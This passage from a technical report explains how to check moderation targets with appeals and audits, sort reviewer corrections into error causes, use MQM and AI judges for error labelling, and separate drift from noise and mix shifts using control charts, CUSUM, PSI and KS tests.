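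The formula gives a valid ceiling on recall only if T is an upper limit on the number of correct removals. An audit's best estimate can be too low. Suppose a platform makes 100 removals, all correct, and misses 5 posts, so its true recall is 100/105, or 95.2%. If an audit estimates that 95 removals were correct, the formula gives a ceiling of 95/100, or 95%, which is below the true recall.

### What can break these limits

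The most likely fault is a mismatch between the counts of reversals and removals. Every reversal counted must belong to one of the removals in D. A platform therefore can't divide June's reversals by June's removals, because some of those reversals concern posts it removed in May. A table of restored posts may also include bulk restorations after a faulty software release. Agarwal and colleagues would look for such a mismatch first whenever the check shows a missed target.

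The second review must also use the same evidence, policy and standard as the first. If the platform restores posts whenever it is in doubt, the number of reversals no longer measures errors by the original standard. The recall limit also requires that D include every system that removes violating posts in the category. If another team's removals are missing from D, the calculated upper limit is too low and the platform may appear to have missed a target it met.

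If the model, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a rule in the same way, appeals fail, audits look good and the check misses the resulting errors.

The word "accuracy" can hide another problem. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish accuracy indicators without defining the term, and Agarwal and colleagues identify three possible meanings:

| Basis for "accuracy" | Can reversed appeals test it? |
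|---|---|
| The share of decisions that complaints did not overturn | No, because the figure comes from the same appeals |
| The share that experts confirmed in a random sample | Yes, because the sample is independent of the appeals |
| A description in words | No, because there is no number to test |

A platform that uses the first definition can raise its measured accuracy by granting fewer appeals. Even a figure from a random sample only describes what happened, so the check also needs a target that the platform set beforehand.

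### Comparing appeals with an audit

If a platform has no declared target, it may seem natural to compare its reversals with an audit instead. Suppose an audit finds, with 97.5% confidence, that at most 3% of one million removals, or 30,000, were wrong. If the platform has reversed 47,000, it seems to have made more errors than the audit suggested.

Agarwal and colleagues show that comparing reversals with the audit's upper limit for wrongful removals can't measure moderation quality. Reversals never exceed the true number of wrongful removals, so they can exceed the upper limit only if the true number does too. If the audit is sound, that happens at most 2.5% of the time, whether 1% or 20% of removals are wrong, because the upper limit rises as moderation gets worse. The comparison instead tests the measurements. When reversals do exceed the limit, the likely cause is a biased sample, mismatched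 records or an unlucky audit, which is worth investigating.

A target check that finds nothing also doesn't show that a platform is doing well. Reversals may be few because users don't know how to appeal or because the platform rejects valid appeals. Sometimes the check cannot find a problem at all. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals cannot exceed a 3% budget, even if every removal was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues would label such a result "uninformative" rather than "no finding", using a rule that the platform sets before it looks at the data.

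### Choosing between audits and appeals

Appeals take little work to use because the platform already holds the records, and they are often numerous. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures showing that users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in two years and that platforms overturned about 30% of them. By contrast, auditing 300 receipts takes 7.5 hours at the queue's average of 90 seconds each, and probably longer if experts do it carefully. Repeating the audit for every combination of language, country and device would soon take more time than the ordinary queue.

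But only an audit can estimate the error rate or find mistakes that nobody has a reason to contest. Its labels have to be very accurate because errors are rare. Reviewers who wrongly reject 4% of valid receipts would find about 12 apparent errors among 300 receipts that the model had correctly approved. A second expert should confirm each apparent error before it is included in the estimate.

Audits also protect people who seldom appeal. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts in each of two communities, 5% of the removals in each are wrong, and its target is an error rate of at most 3%. In the first community, users successfully appeal 80% of the wrongful removals, so 4,000 removals (4%) are reversed and the platform can see that it missed its target. In the second, users successfully appeal only 20%, so 1,000 removals (1%) are reversed and the platform appears to have met it. A random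 audit of 1,000 removals in the second community would find about 50 errors, with a confidence interval from 3.7% to 6.5%. The whole interval is above 3%, so the audit would show that the platform missed its target there too.

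## How should corrections be sorted into error categories?

The receipt service's reviewers change 180 of the 1,500 decisions they see each day. The team can't tell what to fix from this 12% correction rate alone. If the model misreads clear receipts, the team should improve it. But retraining won't help much with photographs too blurred for anyone to read, or with a policy that two careful people would interpret differently.

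A useful set of categories starts with who can fix the fault. An analyst can check the day's corrections against the photographs, the policy and the logs, and assign each correction a cause.

| Cause | Example | Who can fix it | English | Spanish | Total |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model | It misreads a clear total | Model developers | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Source data | The employer's spending limit is missing, or two records conflict | Employer | 12 | 9 | 21 |
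| Capture | The photograph is blurred or cuts off the date | Upload app's developers | 18 | 27 | 45 |
| Guideline | The alcohol rule supports both answers | Policy's author | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| Reviewer | Someone changes a correct decision by mistake | Reviewers' trainer | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Interface | The screen shows day and month in a misleading order | Review tool's developers | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Other | | | 3 | 1 | 4 |
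| Total | | | 120 | 60 | 180 |

Reviewers correct 20% of Spanish receipts and 10% of English ones, but most of the gap comes from problems with the photographs (capture) rather than from the model misreading Spanish. Capture problems account for corrections on 9% of the Spanish receipts in the queue and 1.5% of the English ones. Model faults account for corrections on 4% of the Spanish receipts (12 of 300) and 4.5% of the English ones (54 of 1,200). If Spanish photographs led to corrections at the same rate as English ones, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 2.5.

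Slices with the same correction rate can also need different fixes. Taxi receipts and restaurant bills might each have 24 corrections in 200 reviews. If 18 of the taxi corrections come from unreadable photographs, the app could ask people to take another picture. If 16 of the restaurant corrections come from the alcohol rule, the employer needs to rewrite the rule, because better photographs won't help.

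In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) built a similar scheme for AI agents. When an agent's request to an outside service fails, the agent may have invented a wrong setting, the service may be down, or the service may have returned garbled data that the agent didn't check. The user sees much the same failure in all three cases. The researchers studied 1,196 failures from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems, and attributed 51.7% to the agent, 47.5% to outside conditions and 0.8% to a mixture.

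These shares depend on where the failures came from. Faults in outside tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub failures but 2.8% of the 397 failures from research papers. The receipt service would probably find a different mix of causes in appeals than in its review queue.

### Rules for a usable scheme

Each correction needs one main category, or the counts won't add up to 180. Since a blurred restaurant bill may also raise a question about alcohol, the analyst can ask these questions in order and stop at the first "yes":

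1. Was the model's decision clearly right? If so, the fault lies with the reviewer or the interface.
2. Is a necessary part of the receipt unreadable in the photograph? (Capture)
3. Were the employer's records incomplete or contradictory? (Source data)
4. Does the policy support both answers? (Guideline)
5. Did the model make a mistake despite a readable receipt, complete records and a clear rule? (Model)

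The order of the questions affects the counts. If 10 of the 45 capture corrections also involve an unclear rule, asking about the rule first would reduce capture faults from 45 to 35 and raise guideline faults from 27 to 37. The team should therefore store every contributing cause and use the order only to choose the main one. Li and colleagues assign each fault to the earliest stage where the evidence shows it arose, or to its first visible sign if the origin is unclear. This is less arbitrary than a fixed list, but it requires detailed logs.

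The scheme also needs a severity grade. Suppose an error that changes a payment by more than $50 is major and counts for five points, while any other error is minor and counts for one. If 6 of the 66 model faults and 18 of the 27 guideline faults are major, the model faults score 90 and the guideline faults 99, so fixing the guideline becomes more urgent. If a major error counted for three points instead, the model faults would again rank first, by 78 to 63. A team that reports a weighted score should publish the weights and raw counts with it.

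An "other" category catches faults that nobody anticipated. Here it holds 2% of corrections. If it grows past a preset limit, such as 5%, someone should read those receipts and look for a shared cause. Li and colleagues added a category only when several failures shared a mechanism and fit no existing category. They then recoded the earlier failures to keep the counts comparable.

A small "other" share doesn't prove that the list of categories is complete. In *CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, a language model assigned failure codes and used "other" in fewer than 0.5% of runs. But the researchers had told it to include any category that even partly matched, which would keep "other" small even if the list were poor. A separate code for "not enough evidence" also helps, because those cases require better logs rather than a change to the list.

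### Weak model or missing knowledge?

The two kinds of gap that Luo and Gao audited differ in who can fix them. Meta can improve a chatbot that overlooks a delivery price in a business's records, but only the business can supply a missing price. Their scheme gives each conversation one of seven end states:

- full resolution
- partial resolution
- an invalid conversation, such as spam, that the chatbot handled well
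- an unfinished conversation that the chatbot handled well
- a model-capability gap only
- a knowledge-coverage gap only
- both gaps

The states for invalid and unfinished conversations keep spam and customer departures from automatically counting as chatbot failures. The last state records conversations with both a model gap and a knowledge gap, which a strict order of precedence would count under only one. If 10 of 100 conversations have only a model gap, 6 have only a knowledge gap and 4 have both, the model success rate is 86% and the knowledge coverage rate is 90%.

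Separate AI judges answer narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chatbot followed the business's procedure, and fixed rules combine the answers into an end state. The system finds missing data by listing the customer's requests and then checking each one. Luo and Gao point out that changing the order of the rules can change the reported results for the same conversations, so the team also has to record the version of the rules.

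Assigning a fault to only one side is difficult because it requires correctly judging both that one gap is present and that the other is absent. If each judgment is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time. This may partly explain why Meta's first audit found its judge no better than chance at detecting model-capability gaps.

### Edits that keep or replace the decision

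Shahid and colleagues distinguish edits that keep an agent's decision from edits that replace it, and the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol has an optional field to record which kind each edit is. Frequent replacements suggest that the agent's judgment is at fault, not just its wording.

The boundary between keeping a decision and replacing it can be unclear. In the protocol's example, a reviewer makes a support reply more sympathetic and adds that they have requested a goodwill credit for the customer. The record marks the original decision as kept, although one could reasonably call the credit a new decision. The receipt service would face the same problem if a reviewer kept an approval but corrected the total from 485.00 to 48.50, reducing the payment by $436.50. The protocol leaves the choice to each organisation. A simple rule would be to count any change to what the company pays as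 a replacement.

### The MQM typology for translation

Translation has one of the most developed error schemes, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Annotators mark each error in a text and assign it a severity and a category, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group*, by the group developing the scheme at the web-standards body W3C, lists more than 100 types of error. It advises users to check for as few types as their purpose allows and to use "other" extremely rarely.

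Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested MQM on translations from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. Professional translators marked errors in ten versions of each text, including human translations. The penalty was 0.1 points for a minor punctuation error, 1 for any other minor error, 5 for a major error and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and found that 5 best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart.

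The MQM ratings differed sharply from the competition's original ratings. For Chinese to English, crowd workers had ranked one human translation last of nine, while the MQM ratings put it second of ten, behind only the other human translation. Across all Chinese-to-English systems, the two rankings were negatively correlated. For English to German, where researchers and translators had supplied the original ratings, the correlation was low but positive.

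This difference probably comes more from the raters' expertise than from the categories. Freitag and colleagues also had professionals and crowd workers rate the translations on the same 0-to-6 scale, without marking errors. The professionals' rankings mostly matched the MQM ones, while the crowd workers placed that human translation seventh.

The categories are more useful for deciding what to improve. In the English–German texts, punctuation accounted for 20% of errors but less than 2% of the machine translations' penalty points, while mistranslation accounted for more than half of those points. Machine translations lost 4.3 times as many points as human translations for mistranslation, but 0.4 times as many for adding material not in the original.

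WMT now relies mainly on a simpler method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark errors without assigning categories, then score the translation from 0 to 100 (*Beyond Prompts*, 2026). In 2025, professional annotators used ESA for all but two language pairs (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). A competition mainly needs a ranking, so it can omit error categories, which take a long time to assign.

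Developers have more reason to keep the categories. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) argues that methods such as MQM are laborious but, unlike a single score, provide information for improving a system. Companies also use MQM to check commercial translations. *What is MQM*, a help page from the translation-software company Smartling, suggests that a rise in terminology errors may mean the glossary needs updating, and a rise in style errors may point to gaps in the style guide.

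An MQM category describes what is wrong with a text but not why. W3C's *MQM Terminology* therefore lists the root cause as a separate attribute, alongside type and severity. The receipt service also needs to record type and cause separately, because one type of error, such as a wrong total, could come from the model, the photograph or the reviewer.

### Finding confused pairs

A table of confused pairs shows which categories people mix up. Suppose two analysts independently assign causes to 100 corrections.

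| First analyst | Second: model | Second: capture | Second: guideline | Second: all others | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model | 30 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 37 |
| Capture | 14 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
| Guideline | 2 | 0 | 13 | 1 | 16 |
| All others | 2 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 48 | 17 | 16 | 19 | 100 |

The two analysts agree on the 71 corrections on the diagonal. Of the 29 disagreements, 18 are between the model and capture categories. In 14 of those 18, the first analyst blames the photograph and the second blames the model, so they probably differ over how blurred a photograph must be before it counts as unreadable. They could settle this with a test, such as whether a colleague who hasn't seen the model's answer can read the total.

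Merging the two categories would raise agreement from 71% to 89%, but the team would no longer know whether to improve the model or the app. Merging categories makes more sense when the same people would make the same repair.

The same kind of table can compare the model's labels with the corrected ones. If the model often labels client meals as staff meals but rarely does the reverse, the team can look for details it misses in client meals, such as a guest's name. The team should divide each count by its row total, because otherwise common labels produce the largest numbers even when the model usually gets them right.

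*Repair or Resample* (2026) reports a case of an unclear boundary between categories. Three people classified 536 failures in multi-agent AI systems. They agreed least on a category covering repeated or stalled progress, with a kappa of 0.374. This category also made up 86 of the 123 labels that the researchers added when they settled the final annotations, so they wrote an explicit rule for it.

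### Hasty codes and disagreement about causes

Reviewers who must choose a reason code before they can open the next receipt may pick whichever is nearest the top of the menu. To test for this, the team can show the codes in random order and check whether reviewers choose the top one more often. Even careful reviewers often can't identify the cause, because a wrong total looks the same whether the model misread the photograph or the app damaged it during upload. It is better for reviewers to record only what was wrong, using a short menu, and for analysts with access to the logs to assign causes to a random sample. A sample of 100 corrections would give each cause's share to within about 10 percentage points.

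Trained analysts disagree too, though clearer rules seem to help. In Li and colleagues' pilot, kappa was about 0.3 to 0.4. After they revised the definitions and boundary rules, a second person independently coded 150 GitHub failures, and kappa was 0.71 for who was responsible and 0.65 for the exact type of failure. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts reached a kappa of 0.85 after five rounds of labelling and revision on a sample of 50 research attempts by AI agents. If they relabelled the same attempts each time, some of the agreement may have come from remembering earlier discussions, so a fresh sample would be a better test.

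Jarmak treats such disagreement as evidence about the categories themselves and recommends reading about 100 cases in full before automating anything. A team that starts with a ready-made AI judge would apply someone else's categories and could miss failures specific to its own system.

### Can language models assign the categories?

A language model could cheaply assign a cause to every correction, and models can come close to human coders on narrow questions. *CheckerBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can write programs that search code for faults. On 600 yes-or-no judgments about the agents' work, an AI judge agreed with the majority of three people with a kappa of 0.852, while the people agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.872. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because a majority label is usually less noisy than one person's.

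Finer categories are harder to assign. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that models could sometimes recognise broad kinds of failure in debates between AI agents but struggled to trace a failure to a particular turn. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two people classifying reasoning errors reached an agreement of 0.906 (kappa), but two AI judges agreed on only 71.3% of 600 outputs. The judges' agreement was 90.3% for outputs with no failure, 7.7% for unnecessary calculation after a correct answer and 0% for an early mistake that silently spread. People can therefore apply the scheme consistently, but a team still has to test whether its model can.

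*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four models with professional translators using MQM. These F1 scores measure how often two annotators marked overlapping text as an error and, in every row except the first, gave it the same category.

| Error | Person and person | Model and person |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any category | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
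| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Currency format | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The models nearly matched people on mistranslation, the most common category, but did far worse on punctuation and missed some rare categories entirely. People also had low agreement with each other, so even a model that matched it wouldn't be a reliable guide to what needs fixing. The four models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, are well behind the best available in late 2026, so newer ones may do better. The strongest AI evaluator in *Beyond Prompts* found errors as well as experts did, at about a twentieth of the cost, but finding errors is a different task from sorting them into detailed categories.

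Models can also lack the evidence they need to identify a cause. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three AI judges the same final answers from multi-agent systems, along with the correct answers and the same definitions of failure, but the judges still disagreed about the detailed causes. Similarly, a model that sees only a wrong total and its correction would need at least the photograph, the policy and the processing log to identify the cause.

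People can instead revise a model's suggested codes. According to Almaghout and colleagues, this approach uncovered missed errors and reduced annotation time by up to 12% in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025). But people may also adopt the suggestions, as in the theme-labelling experiment described earlier. In Li and colleagues' study, a human coder and a language model agreed on GitHub failure types with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.65 between two people. The researchers had used a model to propose candidate labels, which may have inflated the 0.81.

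Before relying on automatic codes, Jarmak would therefore compare them with expert labels on a separate sample that includes enough of each kind of failure. The team could then automate the categories the model codes accurately and leave new, ambiguous or serious failures to people.

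## How is drift told apart from noise and changes in traffic?

Suppose the correction rate in the receipt service's queue rises from 12% to 14.3%. The rise could come from chance, a change in the kinds of receipt that reach reviewers, or drift. Drift is a lasting change in the inputs, the labels, the guidelines, the reviewers or the relation between them.

Regular cycles can also look like drift. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) tracked the Google Play Store's moderation decisions in December 2025. The automated share of German-language decisions often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. Someone comparing each Friday with the next day could have mistaken this cycle for a change in the system. Comparing whole weeks, or the same day in different weeks, avoids this mistake.

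### Five kinds of change

| What changes | Example at the receipt service |
|---|---|
| Inputs | More restaurants print on thermal paper, which fades |
| Frequency of labels | Employees submit more invalid claims |
| Relation between input and correct label | Forgers copy a taxi firm's layout, so receipts that look the same as before are more often invalid |
| Guideline | The employer stops paying for alcohol |
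| Reviewers | Tired reviewers reject more valid claims |

In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) define real drift as a change in p(y|x), the probability of each correct label y for a given input x. Virtual drift is a change in the inputs that doesn't change p(y|x). A change in the frequency of labels can also change p(y|x), just as prevalence changes the precision of the model's flags. For example, faint totals might be ten times as common among invalid receipts as among valid ones. If the share of invalid receipts then rises from 5% to 10%, the chance that a receipt with a faint total is invalid rises from 34% to 53%.

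Guideline changes can affect many labels at once. In *PrionNER* (2026), a collection of annotated articles on prion disease, annotators at first left the word "brain" unlabelled and later marked it as an anatomical location.

Reviewers' performance can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of normal mammograms they called normal, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine image annotators who had passed attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points from the first half of a session to the second. They picked these nine from a much larger group, so chance may explain some of the falls.

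### Three checks that separate the causes

The service can rerun its current model on a frozen set of old receipts, ask current reviewers to relabel old receipts without seeing the earlier answers, and compare the queue with a random audit labelled by experts. Each cause should produce a different pattern of results across these checks.

| Cause | Model on frozen receipts | Reviewers on old receipts | Random audit of new receipts |
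|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Outputs change | Labels stay the same | Error rate may change |
| Inputs, label frequency or their relation | Outputs stay the same | Labels stay the same | Error rate, or the share of invalid receipts, changes |
| Guideline | Outputs stay the same | Labels change where the new rule applies | More errors by the new rule, but not by the old one |
| Reviewers | Outputs stay the same | Labels change under either version of the rules | Experts find no change in the model's error rate |
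| Routing | Outputs stay the same | Labels stay the same | Overall error rate stays the same while the queue's correction rate moves |

To tell the effect of a guideline change from a change in reviewers, the team can give the old rules to a randomly chosen half of reviewers. If only the reviewers using the new rules differ from the earlier labels, the guideline change caused the difference.

When annotators relabel the same items, some differences are ordinary inconsistency. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether contrasts in research papers were annoying, and each saw 80 items a second time without warning. One repeated 61 of the 80 labels and the other 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which suggests noise. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away. This annotator's rate of "annoying"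 labels on recent papers had risen from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches, but 80 repeats were too few to confirm or rule out a shift of that size.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) recommends relabelling a small fixed set at the start of every batch. It also recommends reporting kappa for each batch, because a pooled score can look high even when the last batches are much worse.

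An AI judge that supplies labels needs the same check. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of items with human labels. A decline in the product can't affect those items, so a change in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify because it also set off the product alarm, but the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. If the judge and product alarms go off close together, the method always attributes the change to the judge, so it could miss a real decline in the product that coincides with a judge update.

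A frozen set also becomes dated. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues point out that fixed cases can show that a judge has changed, but not whether it is reliable on current cases. They recommend using the fixed set alongside clinicians' reviews of new cases.

### Noise in a correction rate

A control chart shows how far a rate normally moves by chance. For a correction rate p and n reviews a day, the usual limits are

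p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The square root is the standard deviation, or sigma, that chance alone would produce. A slice with 100 reviews a day and a 12% correction rate has a sigma of 3.25 points, so its limits run from about 2% to 22%. The rate could almost double without crossing the upper limit. For all 1,500 items in the queue, the limits are 9.5% and 14.5%.

Pooling ten days of data from the small slice narrows its limits to 8.9% and 15.1%, but the older data then delay the detection of new problems. If the true rate jumped to 18%, the ten-day average would typically take six days to cross the upper limit.

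CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small departures instead. For rises, it calculates

S today = max(0, S yesterday + today's rate − normal rate − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the rise that the team wants to detect. To detect a rise from 12% to 15%, k would be 1.5 points. Daily rates of 16%, 14% and 17% would then bring S to 2.5, 3.0 and 6.5, although none of those days is unusual alone.

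With h set at 15 points, this CUSUM would raise a false alarm roughly once a year in the small slice and detect a lasting rise to 15% after about 10 days on average. The daily three-sigma limits give false alarms at a similar rate but would take about 25 days to detect the same rise, so CUSUM is better for small, lasting changes. A separate sum can track falls. Iovine and colleagues argue that only worsening performance should trigger an alarm, but in a review queue a falling correction rate also deserves attention because reviewers may have stopped checking.

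Partial pooling helps when a slice has too few reviews for any of these charts. It moves the slice's rate towards the overall rate:

estimate = (n × slice's rate + m × overall rate)/(n + m).

The weight m is the number of reviews the overall rate counts for. If reviewers correct 8 of 25 receipts in a slice, the raw rate is 32%. With m at 100 and an overall rate of 12%, the estimate is 16%. If the slice stays at 32% for 250 reviews, the estimate rises to 26%. FairMon has a similar smoothing option. Smoothing makes a real problem in a small slice look mild at first, especially if m is too large.

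Full pooling can hide such a problem. Li simulated a decline in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that combined all topics never detected a mild decline, even when a strong judge scored 30% of items, but separate monitors for each topic did.

### Many slices and many days

Separate monitors produce more false alarms. If the service tests 20 independent slices, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

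1 − 0.975²⁰ = 40%.

A Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 20 slices and an overall risk of 5%, each slice gets 0.25%. In a slice with 100 reviews, this raises the upper alarm limit from 18.4% to 21.1%, so the team will miss more real changes.

The correction must also cover tests repeated across days. Twenty tests a day, each at a 0.25% significance level, still have a 78% chance of producing at least one false alarm within 30 days. Li tested the common practice of repeating a 5% significance test on a rolling window whenever a new label arrives. It raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing changed.

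Li's alternative is a test that stays valid however often the team looks. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each new label that the rate has changed. To detect a rise above 12%, the team could multiply the stake by

1 + λ × (label − 0.12),

where the label is 1 for a correction and 0 otherwise, and the team chooses λ before seeing it. With λ at 0.5, each correction multiplies the stake by 1.44 and each confirmation by 0.94. If the rate is still 12%, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

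### When the mix changes

The rise from 12% to 14.3% needs no change in either language. When the number of Spanish receipts in the queue grows from 300 to 900, as in the earlier example of rising routed volume, the totals become:

| | English | Spanish | Whole queue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 120 of 1,200 (10%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 180 of 1,500 (12%) |
| After | 120 of 1,200 (10%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 300 of 2,100 (14.3%) |

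This is a mix shift. A control chart wouldn't dismiss it as noise, because the upper limit for 2,100 reviews is 14.1%.

Standardisation removes the effect by applying each slice's current rate to a fixed mix:

standardised rate = sum over slices of (fixed share × current rate).

If the shares had stayed at 80% English and 20% Spanish, the new rate would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%, so the whole increase comes from the change in language mix.

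An overall rate can even move in the opposite direction from the rate in every slice. If the English rate had fallen to 9% and the Spanish rate to 18%, reviewers would have corrected 270 of the 2,100 receipts, or 12.9%. The correction rate would have improved in both languages but worsened overall, a case of Simpson's paradox. The standardised rate would have fallen to 10.8%.

The choice of fixed mix matters when slices move in opposite directions. If the English rate fell to 8% and the Spanish rate rose to 24%, the standardised rate would fall from 12% to 11.2% with the old mix but rise from 14.3% to 14.9% with the new one. The team should therefore also publish the rate for each slice.

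Standardising by language also can't correct for changes within a language. If the 600 extra Spanish receipts are easier than the original 300, the Spanish correction rate will fall even though the model makes as many mistakes as before. The random audit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which receipts the model sends to reviewers.

### Tests on inputs and scores

Some tests need no labels. The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to monitor credit models, compares the share of items in each group now (pⱼ) with the share in a reference period (qⱼ):

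PSI = sum over groups of (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ/qⱼ).

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one and anything higher a substantial one. When the share of Spanish receipts with confidence below 0.90 rises from 15% to 45%, the PSI for the two confidence groups is 0.46. For all 10,000 receipts, the share rises only from 15% to 21% and the PSI is 0.02, so a team that calculated only the overall PSI would find no substantial change.

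The conventional cut-offs ignore sample size. With ten groups and a large reference sample, the PSI of m new items averages about 9/m even if nothing has changed, or 0.18 for 50 items. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) notes that fixed cut-offs lead to a new model too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe setting the cut-off by drawing many samples of size m from the reference shares, calculating the PSI of each, and taking the value that only 5% exceed. For ten groups, that cut-off is about 0.17 with 100 items and 0.01 with 1,500.

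The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of scores without grouping them. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative shares:

D = maximum over s of |share of new scores up to s − share of old scores up to s|.

For the receipts as a whole, D is at least 0.06, because the share scoring below 0.90 rose by six points. If nothing had changed, D between two samples of 10,000 would exceed about 0.02 only 5% of the time, so the KS test detects the change that the overall PSI missed. But it also detects changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues show that with 100,000 customers, a shift from 50% to 50.5% male gives a p-value of 0.15%.

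*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compared these tests in simulated 30-day periods, using census records with 14 attributes and a PSI threshold of 0.2.

| Items a day | Days with a false PSI alarm | Days with a false KS alarm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Singh then raised people's ages gradually over ten days. For a 20-year shift, the KS test raised its first alarm after 2.0 days on average and PSI after 2.6. For a five-year shift, the KS test took 7.4 days and PSI took 5.2. Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results don't support this because they list identical counts with and without it.

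### How well detectors find real changes

Other detectors track the model's errors, so they need labels. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) compared several of them on simulated data streams. Each stream had 20,000 items and either no change or one change at the halfway point. The false-alarm column gives the share of runs with a false alarm.

| Detector | What it watches | False alarms | Missed changes | Delay in items |
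|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| ADWIN | Errors in two parts of an adjustable window | 18% | 60% of changes in a numerical threshold | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | Errors compared with their lowest rate so far | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page–Hinkley | Accumulated errors, as in CUSUM | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3 | Inputs only | 0% | Every change in the relation between input and label | 1,000 |
| Oda's method | Inputs and their relation to labels | 0% | None | 500–1,650 |

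A delay of 690 items is less than half a day for the whole review queue but a week for a slice with 100 reviews a day. Oda's method did best and gave no false alarms in 40 runs, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. Its developer also ran the comparison and left the other detectors on default settings. When Oda tuned Page–Hinkley to give no false alarms, the detector missed all the threshold changes. Li found a similar trade-off with a carefully tuned Page–Hinkley detector, which kept to its false-alarm limit but caught one real change of judge in only 8% of runs.

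Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that they generally did worse when drift was gradual. Performance also depended on the model whose errors the detector monitored. On one dataset, a detector called DDM averaged 238,456 items between false alarms with one model and 1,408 with another. A team therefore can't rely on published false-alarm rates and should test a detector on its own past data, including periods when nothing changed.

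Medical studies of CUSUM show the same tension between false alarms and detection delay. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports few false alarms and short delays when tracking a model's sensitivity. *KAISEN* (2026), which introduces a tool for auditing clinical risk models, tested thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 sigma in 48 runs with artificial drift. The strictest threshold eliminated false alarms in one group of patients but lengthened the delay, during which a degraded model would keep scoring people. Average delays can also look too short because they exclude runs in which the monitor never detected the change.

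Evidence from live systems is much scarcer. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* reviewed 44 studies and found that many proposed designs but fewer tested them in realistic production settings. The Israeli health provider Clalit uses a live model to predict which patients will need hospital care. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the results of one blood test in mid-2023. Investigators traced it to a new testing kit that laboratories had adopted in March, so detection took a few months. The paper does not report how many false alarms the monitoring system raised.

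### Is input drift worth an alarm?

The Clalit case also supports an objection to monitoring inputs: many changes barely affect a model's decisions. In a retrospective simulation, uncorrected test results would have moved nearly 10% of patients' risk scores by more than 0.1 percentage points 18 months after the switch, and about 1% by more than one point. In Oda's simulations, retraining after a change in inputs alone used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by only 0.002, but retraining after one change in the relation between input and label raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862.

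Checking inputs is still useful because labels often arrive too late. Du Pisanie and colleagues explain that a bank may have to wait 12 months to learn whether borrowers default, so it checks inputs in the meantime. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 items, real drift took exactly 1,000 items longer to detect, but the delay did not affect detection of input drift. The receipt service gets labels from its queue every day, but it gets labels for automatic decisions only as fast as it can audit them.

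Input drift can also cause harm before any outcome is known. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a new lender that checks everyone's credit file for marketing. A model that treats recent checks as a warning sign would then rate people as riskier, even though their ability to repay hadn't changed.

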